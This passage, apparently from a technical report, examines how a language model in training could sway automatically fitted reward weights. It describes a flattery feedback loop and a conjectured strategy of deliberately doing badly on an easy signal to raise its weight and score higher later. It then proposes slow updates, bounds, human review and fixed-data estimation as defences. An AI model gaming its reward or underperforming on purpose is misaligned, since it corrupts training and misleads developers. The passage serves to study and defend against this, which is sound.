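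The trained agents solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete attempts and test results, and 44.5% before training. This suggests that moderate agreement can be enough for useful training. But the comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

### When the model can influence the weights

A program that estimates weights from the model's own answers gives the model another way to affect its reward, even if the model doesn't plan to. Under the gradient method, for example, a little flattery may raise users' ratings. As flattery becomes more common, the ratings respond to it more strongly, so the method gives them more weight. This further increases the reward for flattery, until nearly every answer contains it.

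Using a trusted check to estimate the weights removes only some of this danger, because Frankel and Kartik showed that weights refitted to the resulting data are usually too high. A model that understood the program could also do badly on an easy signal to increase that signal's weight, then score higher on it later. This would require planning across many updates and remains conjecture.

Slow updates give developers time to notice if the model is pushing a weight up. If a weight can rise by at most 5% per update, it takes at least about 14 updates to double. Slower updates may also do little harm to accuracy. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, changing the weights every two, four or eight steps instead of every step lowered average accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

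Slow changes can still add up, so the weights also need limits. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights in their method stays bounded, but the bound can be very loose. It allows a ratio of about 400 to 1 with three signals, equal starting weights, gradients no larger than 1 and values of τ that add up to 1. Developers can set tighter limits from their own measurements. In the worked revision, the estimates for B support a share between 5% and 18%, so a program could adjust B's share within that range and stop for human review at either end.

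The best protection is to estimate the weights from data that the model did not choose. Yao and colleagues fit their weights before training and keep them fixed, so the model can't influence them, but such weights can go out of date. Developers can compromise by estimating the weights from prompts selected in advance, answers drawn at random from both current and earlier checkpoints, and verdicts from the trusted check. The current model still writes some of the answers, so this reduces its influence without eliminating it. Developers could therefore let the program lower the weight of an easily gamed signal automatically but require a person to approve any increase.

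None of these studies tested whether a model in training can shift the weights in its own favour, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Researchers could test this by adding a worthless signal that is easy to raise, such as the number of compliments in an answer. They could then compare the weight this signal gains when the program uses the trained model's answers with the weight it gains when the program uses a fixed model's answers.
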